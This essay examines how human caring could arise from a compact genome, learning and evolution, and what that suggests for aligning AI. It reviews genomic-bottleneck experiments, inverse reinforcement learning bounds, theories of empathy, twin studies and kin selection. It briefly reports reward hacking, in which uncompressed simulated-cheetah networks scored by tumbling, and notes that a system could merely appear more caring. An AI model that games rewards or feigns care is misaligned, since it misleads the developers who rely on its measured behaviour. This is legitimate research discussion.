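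A small amount of new information can also have large effects when it reuses old parts. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) describes how evolution can duplicate a unit of brain circuitry and put the copy to a new use. If concern for strangers grew out of the machinery for caring for one's young, the change may have needed very few bits. But an AI developer could make a similar change with few bits only if something like the older machinery were already in place.

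### Compressing a trained network

Shuvaev and colleagues in Anthony Zador's group at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory tested whether a small "genome" can hold the abilities of a much larger artificial network. They gave every neuron in the large network a label of ones and zeros, loosely modelled on the chemical markers on real neurons. A second, much smaller network took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. The researchers built the large network by running the small one on every pair of connected neurons.

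The researchers trained the large network on its task for a few steps, then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connection strengths. They replaced the large network's connections with the small network's approximation and repeated the cycle. At the end, they tested how well the large network performed with connections generated by the small one, before it had any training of its own.

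| Task | Compression | Performance before training |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct (98% when fully trained) |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct |
| Sorting colour photographs into ten classes | 92-fold | 76% correct (89% when fully trained) |
| BeamRider, a video game | 492-fold | Close to the trained level |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9-fold | Close to the trained level |

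Guessing would have scored 10 percent on the digits and the photographs. When the researchers shuffled the digit network's connection strengths, its accuracy fell to that level, so the arrangement of the connections mattered, not just their typical size. In BeamRider, performance stayed excellent up to about 3,500-fold compression.

The cheetah result is the most interesting for alignment. Uncompressed networks often learned to move forward by tumbling on their heads or sliding on their backs. Researchers call this reward hacking, or scoring well in a way the designer did not intend. The compressed networks learned only ordinary running. When the researchers raised gravity by half, both kinds did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered much faster. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) concludes from work of this kind that compression filters out accidental quirks of training and keeps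 what reflects the structure of the task.

If this held for values, the genome's limited capacity would help explain why human caring generalises as well as it does. But the evidence is thin. The cheetah learning curves come from four training runs at under fivefold compression, and compression did not always keep what was useful for other tasks. A network built from the compressed digit recogniser learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections. In the photograph network, the early layers carried over well to a new task (reading house numbers), but the last two slowed learning.

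These experiments also differ greatly from biology. The human cortex would need compression by a factor of 100,000 or more, although the method may scale well, because the smallest possible "genome" grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. The bigger difference is that the researchers used gradient descent throughout and fed what each large network had learned back into the next version of the genome. Real genes get no such feedback from a parent's experience, and Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that their feedback step is biologically unrealistic. The experiments show that compact genomes can encode some fairly complex abilities, but they don't show that blind selection would easily find such genomes, and none of the tasks required caring about others.

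### How many examples would it take to learn human values?

The forum post *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that an observer could learn human values only because evolution squeezed human motivation through a few narrow channels. The supporting calculation comes from inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what people want from their behavior.

In 2004 Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng studied a program that learns a task by watching an expert. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features. For a driver, the features might include speed, distance from the car in front and time spent in the correct lane. The program is not given the weights, but it can record how much of each feature the expert gets on average, with later moments counting less according to a discount factor γ. If the program then gets nearly the same amount of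 each feature, it does nearly as well as the expert, whatever the weights are.

The remaining question is how many demonstrations make those averages accurate enough. The errors in the separate features add up, so the more features there are, the more precise each average has to be. To keep the combined error within ε/2, each average must be within ε/(2√k) of its true value. Applying a standard limit on sampling error to all k averages gives the following condition:

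m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k/δ)

Here m is the number of demonstrations, ε is the acceptable loss in performance, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The post sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05 and compares 10 features with 1,000.

| Discount factor | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 (looks about 10 steps ahead) | 1.2 million | 210 million |
| γ = 0.99 (looks about 100 steps ahead) | 120 million | 21 billion |

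With the longer horizon, going from 1,000 features to 10 cuts the number of demonstrations from about 20 billion to about 120 million. The post treats 20 billion as hopeless and 120 million as possibly within reach.

This is too strong a conclusion to draw from the formula, which gives a number of demonstrations that is always enough, though fewer may work. Much of the 20 billion is also unrelated to how complicated the values are. Looking 10 steps ahead instead of 100 cuts the requirement a hundredfold, even with all 1,000 features.

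The assumption that the features are known matters more. A program that learns to drive can measure the distance to the car in front. For caring, the feature would be something like how well another person's life is going, and finding a way to measure that is a large part of the problem. Even a program with the right features would only learn to match the expert's behaviour, which it could do without sharing the expert's motives, so the calculation is about prosocial behaviour more than caring.

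It is also not known whether human values have ten dimensions. The post proposes testing this by having people make a series of choices between pairs of options. If their values had about ten dimensions, predictions of their choices should improve quickly at first and level off after roughly 150 comparisons. For now, the post cites research on language models, including *Alignment is Localized*, which found that just four components of a model's internal activity reproduced nearly the whole effect of training on human preferences.

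One commenter objected that this is the wrong kind of simplicity. A model may also have only one or a few internal directions for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single number. The direction is useful only because the rest of the network already contains much knowledge about elephants. Another participant agreed but thought that knowledge about goodness must still be limited in size, since a model of eight billion parameters, about eight gigabytes, holds a decent approximation of it along with everything else the model knows. Eight gigabytes is ten times the capacity of the human genome, so this example does not show that such a concept could be inborn.

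The most serious objection in the thread is that a short reward function does not make the learned values simple, because experience supplies the rest. If K(x) stands for the length of the shortest program that produces x, then

K(values) ≤ K(genome) + K(experience) + a constant

People could develop complicated values even if the genome contributes little, because a lifetime of experience contains an enormous amount of information. For example, an inborn pleasure in a child's smile could be simple, but a father who has it may come to care about something no gene specifies, such as whether his son is teased for his stammer.

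The same commenter doubted that the genomic bottleneck explains what simplicity human values have. Any learning system that works well has to favour simple solutions, because otherwise it would have too many complicated ones to search through. The post's author replied that each dimension of value may take a long description, but not an arbitrarily long one. This is true, but it doesn't show that values are simple, because the limit could still be very high.

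The objection partly helps the optimists, because if experience supplies most of the content, developers don't have to write down everything a caring person cares about. But it also means that the genome is only one source of a child's caring. Children usually grow up among people who already care about them, and they learn a great deal from how those people behave, so anyone who counts only the genes will underestimate how much information it takes to produce a caring adult.

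### Does a short recipe make the task easy?

The genome's limited capacity supports one part of the argument from evolution. Because genes cannot place individual synapses, no two brains have the same wiring, and the rules that lead to caring must work despite those differences. This gives engineers some reason to hope for a method that does not depend on setting every parameter exactly right. *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome with the compressed layer of a generative model, a type of AI system that produces new examples of what it learned from. Such a model can tolerate changes to its individual parts, but it gives a slightly different result each time. If the comparison is right, a compressed recipe for caring would probably also produce people who care to different degrees.

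The length of a recipe is a poor guide to how hard it is to find. A 32-byte encryption key is no longer than a short phrase, but nobody could find it by guessing, because there are 2²⁵⁶ possibilities and a nearly correct guess works no better than any other. A search can find a long recipe more easily than a short one if partly correct versions of the long one partly work. Parental care probably evolved this way, through small improvements that each left a few more surviving young. Selection also acted on enormous populations over hundreds of millions of years. AI developers have faster methods, but they would need an equally dependable sign that a system had become slightly more caring, rather than just slightly better at appearing so.

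Even a developer who had the genome's instructions for social drives might not be able to use them. Fifty kilobytes of such instructions might produce caring only in a brain that already responds to faces and voices, and only in a child raised by other people.

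## How does a brain that learns come to care?

A mother at work who wonders whether her daughter has eaten lunch is relying on things she has learned, such as who her daughter is and what a missed meal does to a six-year-old. Her concern for her daughter has to attach to these learned ideas. But her genes, which she received decades before her daughter existed, contain no information about which of her neurons would represent the girl. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. He describes a brain's knowledge as a huge set of unlabelled data, parts of which must somehow set off the right inborn reactions.

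### Can genes point to a learned idea?

Turner argued in 2022 that genes mostly can't reward specific thoughts directly. He gave the example of a developer who wants an AI system to value trees. The system will learn what a tree is, but before training nobody knows which of its internal signals will represent trees, so the developer can't write code in advance that reads off how many trees the system believes there are. Turner thought that evolution faced the same obstacle. The fine wiring of the cortex probably starts out random, and even the language area sits in somewhat different places in different people. If so, genes can't build a circuit that detects thoughts about one's family and rewards them.

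Genes can build circuits that respond to raw sensations, because nerve fibres from the eyes, ears and skin reach predictable places in the brain. A circuit connected to the retina might respond to anything with the rough proportions of a baby's face. Turner concluded that the inborn circuits are fairly simple, and that love of one's family develops from them through learning.

Turner saw three possibilities. Genes might overcome the obstacle in a way that AI developers could copy, they might overcome it in a way that developers couldn't copy, or they might not reach most learned ideas at all, in which case people come to care in some other way. He thought the last was by far the most likely. He first put the chance that genes reach several interesting kinds of thought at 8 percent and later lowered it to 3 percent.

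The obstacle might be avoided if ideas formed in predictable places relative to one another, with edges in one area, shapes in the next and people further along. Turner replied that people blind from birth use their visual areas for other tasks, so their idea of a person probably forms somewhere unusual. A circuit wired to the usual place would miss it, yet blind people care about others as much as anyone. On the podcast AXRP, Pope made the related point that selection probably did little to prepare human brains for blindness, since most blind people in ancestral conditions would have died. Ordinary values therefore seem to develop even from unusual experience.

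Blindness is weaker evidence than it seems. *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of Theory of Mind* (Marina Bedny, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Rebecca Saxe, 2009) used brain scans to show that the same regions respond in people blind from birth as in sighted people when they listen to stories about other people's thoughts. This doesn't show that genes use those locations, and a region that handles everybody's thoughts would not distinguish one's own daughter from other people. But the finding removes the main reason to expect blind people's idea of a person to be in a different part of the brain. Blind infants also hear voices and feel touch, so their later concern for others is evidence only against mechanisms that depend on sight.

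Turner's critics suggested several ways genes could locate learned ideas indirectly. One proposed that genes could encode a few rough examples of a thing, and the brain could then find the neuron that responds most strongly to all of them. Turner replied that many schemes of this kind sound plausible until someone tries them. Another critic pointed to imprinting. A newly hatched chick follows any large thing that moves nearby and learns in detail what it looks like. The inborn detector is crude, but it works because the first such thing a chick meets is nearly always its mother, and it fails if the chick meets a human first. Turner and Pope accept that imprinting works this way, but Turner pointed out that it starts from direct sensations, so the genes never had to locate a learned idea.

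A third critic argued that animals had circuits for hunger, fear and mating long before they had a cortex. In the critic's view, the newer parts of the brain learn partly by predicting the bodily signals that these older circuits produce, so the idea of a man with a knife is linked to a racing heart from the start. Turner agreed that some of this probably happens, but asked for evidence that it extends to abstract ideas.

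On AXRP, Pope himself described an experiment that shows how far such ties can reach. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) taught rats that a certain metal lever appeared just before a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to keep away from the lever. Then the researchers gave them drugs that made their bodies severely short of salt, a state they had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, even though the salt water had tasted horrible every time.

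No gene specifies levers, but the taste of salt reaches the brain along a fixed path, and the rats had learned that the lever predicted that taste. Their inborn circuitry only had to make salt desirable, and whatever predicted salt became desirable too. Pope calls this a learned pointer. He and the critics therefore disagree less than they seem to, since both sides think genes can influence what people want through signals that learning connects to ideas. For caring, the question is which inborn signals play the role that the taste of salt played for the rats.

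### Circuits for parental care

Some of the inborn machinery for parental care is known in mice. Virgin male mice usually attack pups, while virgin females and mice that have become parents usually look after them. In *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour* (2014), Zheng Wu and colleagues studied neurons in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, that produce a signalling molecule called galanin. Some of these neurons become active when mice of either sex tend pups.

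That is only a correlation, so Wu and colleagues also manipulated the neurons. Destroying them made both males and females much worse parents. When the researchers used light to switch the neurons on in virgin males, the males stopped attacking pups and groomed them. Virgin males with a genetic defect in part of their sense of smell also cared for pups instead of attacking them. So males that would normally kill pups already have the brain circuits for care, and certain smells help keep them from using those circuits.

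Johannes Kohl and colleagues (2018), in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, found that different subsets of these neurons control different parts of parenting. Stimulating one pathway made mice groom pups more. Stimulating another made mice more willing to climb a barrier to reach pups, but no better at looking after them. The second result is closer to motivation than to a reflex, but it does not show that a mouse wants a pup to be well. The mouse could climb the barrier simply because contact with pups feels good.

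Genetic differences can adjust separate parts of such behaviour. *The genetic basis of parental care evolution in monogamous mice* (Bendesky et al., 2017) compared two closely related species of North American mice. Oldfield mice are monogamous, and both parents put a lot of effort into caring for their young, while deer mice mate with several partners and provide less care. Pups raised by the other species still grew up to care for young as their own species does. The researchers crossed the two species and found 12 stretches of DNA associated with better care in the hybrids' descendants, eight of which affected only one sex.

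One stretch of DNA contained the gene for the hormone vasopressin, which oldfield mice produce less of in the hypothalamus. Giving mice vasopressin made them build poorer nests without changing the rest of their parenting. The hybrids show only that certain DNA is correlated with certain behaviour, but the hormone treatment shows that vasopressin affects nest building.

Researchers can't destroy neurons in human parents, so the human evidence is mostly correlational. Elseline Hoekzema and colleagues (2017), in *Pregnancy leads to long-lasting changes in human brain structure*, scanned 25 women before and after their first pregnancy. The women had lost grey matter in regions involved in understanding other people, and most of the loss was still there two years later. Women who lost more grey matter reported stronger attachment to their babies. First-time fathers showed no comparable change,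 which suggests that pregnancy, rather than parenthood in general, caused the loss. But this correlation doesn't show that the loss caused the attachment.

People can come to care for a baby without having been pregnant. In *Father's brain is sensitive to childcare experiences*, Eyal Abraham and colleagues (2014) scanned 89 first-time parents, including 48 gay fathers raising a child without a mother, while they watched videos of themselves with their infants. In the gay fathers, the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded about as strongly as in mothers who were the main carers, and more strongly than in fathers who left most of the care to their wives. Among all the fathers, those who spent more time on childcare had closer links between the amygdala and a region that helps interpret other people's behaviour.

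Caring for a baby may have changed these men's brains, but the men were not randomly assigned to the role. Men who go to great lengths to have a child may already have been unusually responsive to babies.

### From a cry to concern for an absent child

These studies identify some of the circuits for tending a baby who is present, but parents also care about children they can't see or hear. Suppose a baby girl cries at night and her father picks her up. Six years later, he lies awake because she is on a school trip and may be homesick. Alignment researchers have proposed three main accounts of how he gets from the first response to the second.

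Turner and Pope's shard theory relies mostly on learning. It assumes that the brain constantly learns to predict what it will perceive next, and that reward strengthens thoughts as well as actions. A "shard" is a group of tendencies that were learned from similar rewards and influence decisions in similar situations. The inborn part could be as crude as one circuit that makes crying unpleasant and another that makes a baby's smile pleasant.

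On this account, the father tries a few things, discovers that milk works, and gets a smile from his daughter. Reward strengthens the thoughts that led him to the bottle, including the thought that she was hungry. After several hundred such nights, he readily notices what she needs and prefers plans in which she gets it. Both the thought and the sound of her trigger these tendencies, so he can worry about her when she is 200 miles away.

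The father could also have stopped the noise with earplugs. Turner and Pope argue, in the case of a baby who learns to like juice, that reward strengthens only the thoughts that came before it. By the same reasoning, the father's reward strengthened his thoughts about his daughter. By the time he considered earplugs, he could foresee that they would leave her hungry, and he already cared about that. This explains how a crude reward can produce concern for a real child, but it depends heavily on the order of events, since a father who tried earplugs first would have learned to use them.

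Shard theory predicts that people's concern will be strongest in situations like those in which they learned it. Turner and Pope use this to explain why most people would ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give what the shoes cost to save a child abroad. But the theory has gaps. When a reader asked how simple rewards could produce romantic jealousy, Turner said he didn't know and offered some guesses, including imitation and bad experiences of losing someone's attention.

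Experiments with adults give some support to the idea that reward can teach concern. *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* reports four online studies with 1,500 Americans, in which researchers linked participants' earnings to how another person felt. They proposed that people can learn to value someone's happiness itself, and not merely a sign of it such as a smile. According to USC Dornsife, participants came to care more about a person whose joy had coincided with their own gains, and the effect lasted after the payments stopped, as we would expect if reward can create a value that no longer depends on it. But the participants had spent decades learning to understand and like other people, so the result is weak evidence about how infants first acquire such concern.

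Byrnes gives inborn circuitry a larger role. He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and starts with little knowledge, and a Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which contains drives and reactions that genes specify. The father's first response in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* would go roughly like this:

1. Circuits in his brainstem respond to the cry as a human voice. They switch on an internal signal, or "flag", that normally means another person is present, and they pull his attention to the baby.
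2. Another part of his brain learns to predict the flag from whatever he is thinking about. Because the cry has interrupted his daydreams, it links the flag to his daughter and not to the daydream.
3. The flag briefly turns his attention away from the state of his own body. If imagining her distress produces a feeling at that moment, his inborn circuitry treats the feeling as hers.
4. Because he likes her, her distress feels bad to him and her relief feels good.

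When she is on the school trip, the thought of her switches on the same flag, just as people shudder when someone tells them there is a spider behind them. He imagines her lying awake in a strange bed, and steps 3 and 4 follow.

If the father hated someone, the same circuit would make that person's misery pleasant to him, which is why Byrnes calls it the "compassion / spite circuit". He thinks it also explains why people want others to like them. The circuit is most active at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is often thinking about us, so we learn to want them to feel good when they think about us. If he is right, caring about people and wanting their approval come from the same mechanism, and a developer who copied it would get both, along with spite.

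Byrnes is fairly confident about the inborn detectors and the learned predictions, but calls his specific social circuits speculative and at best oversimplified. Nobody has found the flag, but his best guess is that it is in the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus, where Wu and colleagues found the parenting neurons. He suggests looking for it by tracing where the brain's inborn face detectors send their signals. In a later essay, *Social drives 1*, he develops the compassionate side of the circuit, which he calls "sympathy reward".

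Beren Millidge's account requires the least inborn social machinery. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) starts from the idea that the brain learns a reward model, which estimates how good or bad a situation is. The father has learned from his own experience that being hungry or alone is bad. His daughter's hunger activates some of the same ideas in his brain as his own hunger does, so the model rates her situation as bad too. The same happens when he imagines her homesick on the trip. On this view, empathy begins as a kind of overgeneralisation from oneself to others.

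A small calculation shows both the appeal of this idea and its main difficulty. Suppose that a brain predicts how bad a situation will be by adding two learned weights, one for "someone is in pain" and one for "it is my body". Its own pain counts as −1, so the weights must satisfy

w_pain + w_self = −1

If both start at zero and learn at the same speed, each ends up at −0.5. When someone else is in pain, only the first weight applies, so the brain predicts −0.5 and feels half as bad as it would about its own pain. But then nothing happens to its own body. The true outcome for the brain is 0, and each such experience corrects the first weight a little. Learning settles at

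w_pain = 0, w_self = −1

and the brain no longer minds anyone else's pain.

*Against empathy-by-default* replies to Millidge along similar lines. It argues that one's own situation is not very like another person's, and that brains easily learn different feelings about things that are somewhat alike, such as tofu and feta. Millidge answered that people do become hardened to other people's pain when they see a lot of it. Where they don't, he thought, some other mechanism probably supplies real reward or punishment when the empathic signal occurs. That is sensible, but it means that empathy again needs inborn drives or a suitable upbringing to sustain it. One commenter on the debate, in *I expected quite different argument for empathy*, concluded that a learned reward model provides only the potential for empathy. Millidge similarly describes basic empathy as raw material that evolution or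 training can shape into kind or unkind behaviour.

Evidence also suggests that people can recognise someone else's pain without generalising from their own. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, tested 12 people who had been unable to feel pain since birth. These people judged pain from facial expressions about as well as others did, but tended to underestimate it when they saw an injury without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction. Recognising pain isn't the same as caring about it, but the result fits Byrnes's view that the brain responds to other people's expressions by more than one route.

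The mouse experiments also count against overgeneralisation as a complete explanation. A virgin male mouse has felt hunger and pain, yet it attacks pups until a small group of neurons becomes active, so something specific to parenting makes the difference. Turner and Pope's theory can easily accommodate this finding because it allows any number of inborn rewards, and the finding fits Byrnes's account even better. But the experiments only show how mice treat pups. No one has done a comparable experiment on human concern for strangers, so all three accounts of that concern are hypotheses built from other findings about how brains learn.

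### What twin studies add

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller objected that shard theory comes too close to treating the mind as a blank slate. Studies of twins and adopted children have found genetic influence on nearly every trait that researchers can measure reliably, including moral and political values. Miller thought these findings were hard to reconcile with a theory in which genes supply a few crude rewards and people learn the rest from experience.

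Twin studies compare identical twins, who share essentially all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of those that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more, genes are the likely reason, provided that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike in ways that matter. The simplest estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences, is

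h² = 2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal)

where r is the correlation between twins. Philippe Rushton and colleagues (1986), in *Altruism and Aggression*, gave questionnaires to 573 pairs of adult twins. Altruism scores correlated at 0.53 in identical twins and 0.25 in fraternal twins, which gives a heritability of 0.56.

Later studies used more data or different measures. *The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy* (Abramson et al., 2020) pooled earlier twin studies and separated sharing someone's feelings from understanding them. In *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking* (Cesarini et al., 2009), Swedish twins decided how much real money to give away. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* (Warrier et al., 2018) examined the DNA of about 47,000 customers of the testing company 23andMe who had filled in an empathy questionnaire.

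| Measure | Study | Share of differences linked to genes |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism questionnaire | Rushton and colleagues | 56% |
| Sharing others' feelings | Abramson and colleagues | 48% |
| Understanding others' feelings | Abramson and colleagues | 27% |
| Giving away money | Cesarini and colleagues | About 20% |
| Empathy questionnaire, common DNA variants only | Warrier and colleagues | 11% |

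The DNA estimate is lower partly because it leaves out rare variants, and twin studies may overstate genetic effects if their assumptions fail. The estimate from the giving experiment may be low because a single decision is a noisy measure of generosity. Even so, genetic differences explain part of why some people empathise more than others.

Miller also argued that if genes only set up the reward system before birth, their influence should fade as experience accumulates, but for many traits it grows. Ariel Knafo and Robert Plomin (2006), in *Prosocial Behavior From Early to Middle Childhood*, followed more than 9,000 pairs of British twins and asked adults who knew them how kind and helpful the children were. Genes accounted for 32 percent of the differences between children at age two and 61 percent at age seven. Over the same period, the portion due to the family environment twins share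 fell from 47 percent to 3 percent.

Turner replied that heritability doesn't reveal how genes have their effect. Mathematical ability is heritable, but nobody thinks the genome contains algebra. Genes might affect how quickly certain brain areas learn, or how those areas are connected at the start. On AXRP, Pope said that his first guess for any behavioural trait would be half genes and half environment, and that he was not defending a blank slate. If sugar is more rewarding to some people, they will probably grow up fonder of sweets, but they still have to learn what ice cream is. He admitted that religiosity is harder to explain, and suggested that genes might influence how rewarding people find awe.

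This reply works against Miller's main argument. Heritability measures why people differ, and a trait can depend entirely on genes without being heritable in this sense. Genes build human hands, but most people with fewer than ten fingers lost the others in accidents, so the heritability of finger number is low. Conversely, a strongly heritable trait may depend on learning at every step. Growing heritability is also compatible with learning, because a child who finds company slightly more rewarding will seek out more of it and get more practice at being kind.

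Miller also argued that genes don't need a way to "scan" a finished brain, just as they don't need to scan a finished heart before they can build one. But this misses Turner's point, because a heart develops in the same place in nearly everyone, while a parent's idea of their own daughter forms only after they meet her.

The twin results are a problem for anyone who hopes to learn from ordinary parenting how to instil values. If differences in how families teach kindness make little difference to how kind their children are, the teaching may matter less than parents suppose. This supports Byrnes's complaint that parents get credit for the effects of inherited drives. But twin studies mostly sample families that feed, hold and talk to their children, so they can't show what happens to a child who gets none of this.

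## Why did natural selection favour caring, and what did culture add?

A father who gets up at night for his daughter loses sleep he needs. The genes behind his response must have spread anyway, and biologists have several explanations of how. These explanations cover behaviour, not feelings. Biologists call an act altruistic if it lowers the number of offspring the actor can expect and raises someone else's. A sterile worker ant fits this definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* points out, although it presumably has no intentions. Explaining why helping behaviour spread is therefore only part of explaining why people care.

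### Helping relatives

In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping tends to spread if

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper loses and b is the number the recipient gains. The relatedness r is the chance that both carry copies of a single gene from a shared ancestor. It is 1/2 between parent and child or between full siblings, 1/4 between aunt and niece, and 1/8 between first cousins.

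Suppose that giving away a meal reduces the number of children a woman will later have by 0.2 on average, and increases the recipient's number by 0.6. If the recipient is her daughter, relatedness times benefit (r × b) is 0.3, which is more than 0.2, so a gene for giving away the meal spreads. If the recipient is her niece, r × b is only 0.15 and the gene declines. But if the niece is starving and the meal adds 1.5 children, r × b rises to 0.375 and the gene spreads. For an unrelated child r is zero, so no benefit is large enough for the gene to spread.

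Whether selection favours a gene for helping depends on whether the recipient is more likely than an average member of the population to carry that gene. Someone who helps everybody equally benefits carriers and non-carriers alike, which gives the gene no advantage. This is true even though any two humans share more than 99 percent of their DNA, which some people take to mean that selection should favour kindness to everyone.

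Natural selection can favour caring for relatives even when animals don't recognise them. Many birds feed whatever chick is in their nest, because it is nearly always their own, and cuckoos take advantage of this. A human tendency to respond to any crying baby could have spread in the same way, and it would now extend to adopted children.

Kim Hill and colleagues (2011), in *Co-Residence Patterns in Hunter-Gatherer Societies*, examined 32 foraging societies and found that most people in a band were not closely related. This makes it doubtful that our ancestors mostly dealt with close relatives, as one participant in the discussion of *The curious case of Pretty Good human inner/outer alignment* assumed in order to explain kindness in general.

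### Returned favours

In 1971 Robert Trivers proposed that helping a non-relative can pay if the other is likely to return the favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a game in which the payoffs are offspring:

| | Partner helps | Partner doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| You help | 11 | 0 |
| You don't help | 20 | 5 |

In a single meeting, you do better by not helping, whatever your partner does. But if each meeting is followed by another with probability w, and your partner plays Tit for Tat (helping at first, then copying whatever you did last time), you can expect a total of 11/(1 − w) by always helping and 20 + 5w/(1 − w) by never helping. Always helping is better than never helping when w is above 0.6, and better than helping every second time when w is above about 0.82. Tit for Tat scored highest in the computer tournament that Robert Axelrod and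 Hamilton described in 1981.

Reciprocity also requires animals to recognise each other and remember past favours, and biologists have found few clear examples outside humans. Vampire bats may be one. A bat can starve after a couple of nights without blood, and well-fed bats often regurgitate some for hungry ones. They are more likely to do this for bats that recently fed them.

People can also gain from helping someone who will never repay them, because others hear about it. This matters most when people can choose their partners. Pat Barclay and Robb Willer (2007), in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*, found that players gave more when an observer would then choose a partner than when the observer would only learn how much they gave.

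Biologists who count offspring over a whole lifetime don't regard any of this help as altruism, since the helper gains in the end. It doesn't require caring either, because someone with a good memory and no concern for others could do it.

### Neighbours and groups

Helping can spread without either family ties or memory if helpers mostly meet other helpers, as the philosopher Brian Skyrms explained in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996). Take the payoffs in the table again, but let each pair meet only once. Suppose that a share k of everyone's meetings is with their own type and the rest are random. If helpers make up a proportion p of the population, they do better than non-helpers when

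11k − 4(1 − k)p > 5

A few helpers can start to spread if k is above 5/11, or about 0.45, but they take over completely only if k is above 0.6. At k = 0.5, they stop spreading at a quarter of the population.

Individuals meet others like themselves when offspring settle near their parents, or when people copy successful neighbours. In *Bargaining with Neighbors*, Jason Alexander and Skyrms (1999) simulated players who each demanded a share of a cake and got nothing if their demands exceeded the whole. When players met at random, equal division took over in roughly three-fifths of the runs. When they dealt with their neighbours on a grid and copied whichever neighbour did best, it took over in nearly all of the runs. A participant in the *Pretty Good* thread noted that this argument applies to learned habits as well as genes, because people living between a cooperative cluster and an uncooperative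 one can see which does better.

Living near relatives is not enough, however, for natural selection to favour helping them. Peter Taylor showed in 1992 that in simple models, relatives who stay together also compete for the same space and food, and this competition exactly cancels the benefit of helping one another.

Charles Darwin suggested in 1871 that tribes whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for each other would defeat other tribes. In the 1960s, George Williams and John Maynard Smith argued that such selection between groups is usually weak. A selfish member of an altruistic group benefits from the others' sacrifices without making any, so selfishness should spread within the group long before the group can outcompete its rivals.

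An example shows how both sides can be partly right. Suppose everyone has ten offspring, plus up to five more in proportion to the share of altruists in their group, but each altruist has one fewer.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Offspring per altruist | 13 | 10 | |
| Offspring per selfish member | 14 | 11 | |
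| Altruists in the next generation | 1,040 of 1,320 (79%) | 200 of 1,080 (19%) | 1,240 of 2,400 (52%) |

Altruists become a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the whole population, because groups with more altruists grow faster. This gain lasts only if altruists keep ending up in the same groups.

Some biologists call this selection between groups. Others say that the altruists did well because they had more altruists around them. Hamilton's rule covers this if r stands for any such correlation, not just family ties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent in most if not all cases. The dispute broke out again in 2010, when Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward Wilson attacked kin selection theory in *Nature* and more than a hundred biologists signed a reply. *Contrasting views of kin selection assessed* (2014)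 reports that Jonathan Birch and Samir Okasha reviewed the dispute and concluded that each camp was right about some things and that they had sometimes talked past each other.

It is still unclear how much group selection contributed to human kindness. If it worked through war, it did not favour kindness to everyone. In simulations for *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles, 2007), generosity towards one's own group and hostility towards others evolved together, although neither did well alone.

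### Shared child-rearing

Hrdy had documented how often mothers without support abandoned their infants. In *Mothers and Others* (2009), she turned to the people who provide that support. A chimpanzee mother rarely lets anyone else hold her newborn, but human foragers hand their babies to grandmothers, fathers, older children and neighbours, who may also feed them. Children need food from others for so many years that Hrdy doubts an ancestral mother could have raised several on her own. She argues that babies who could read and charm several carers were more likely to survive, and that this is how humans became so interested in what others think and feel.

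Judith Burkart and colleagues (2014), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Human Hyper-Cooperation*, tested whether members of 15 primate species, including humans, would pull a tray to bring food within their companions' reach but not their own. The species in which mothers get the most help with their young were also the most willing to do this. This is good evidence of a link between shared childcare and willingness to help others, although 15 species is a small sample, and marmosets share childcare without showing anything like the range of human sympathy. Shared childcare also explains concern for the children of one's own camp better than concern for people one will never meet.

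### Why care instead of calculating?

One reason selection might have favoured people who care about others, rather than people who help only when they benefit, is that calculating people make bad partners. Suppose that a partnership is worth 1 to you in an ordinary year, but that in one year out of twenty your partner could gain by betraying you, and you would lose 30. With a calculating partner you can expect 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.55 a year, so you are better off without the partnership. With a partner who would never betray you, you can expect 1. A loyal person will therefore get partnerships that a calculating person cannot, even though they give up the gain from betrayal in the rare bad year. Moshe Hoffman, Erez Yoeli and Nowak (2015) worked out a version of this in *Cooperate Without Looking*, in which people do well by not checking what they would give up by staying loyal.

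The argument works only if others can tell who is loyal. The economist Robert Frank suggested in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions make this possible, because most people can't blush or cry at will. In a 1993 experiment by Frank and colleagues, students talked to strangers for half an hour and then predicted who would cheat them in a game with real money. They did better than chance but were far from perfect. So some people could fake loyalty undetected, which may partly explain why callous people have not disappeared.

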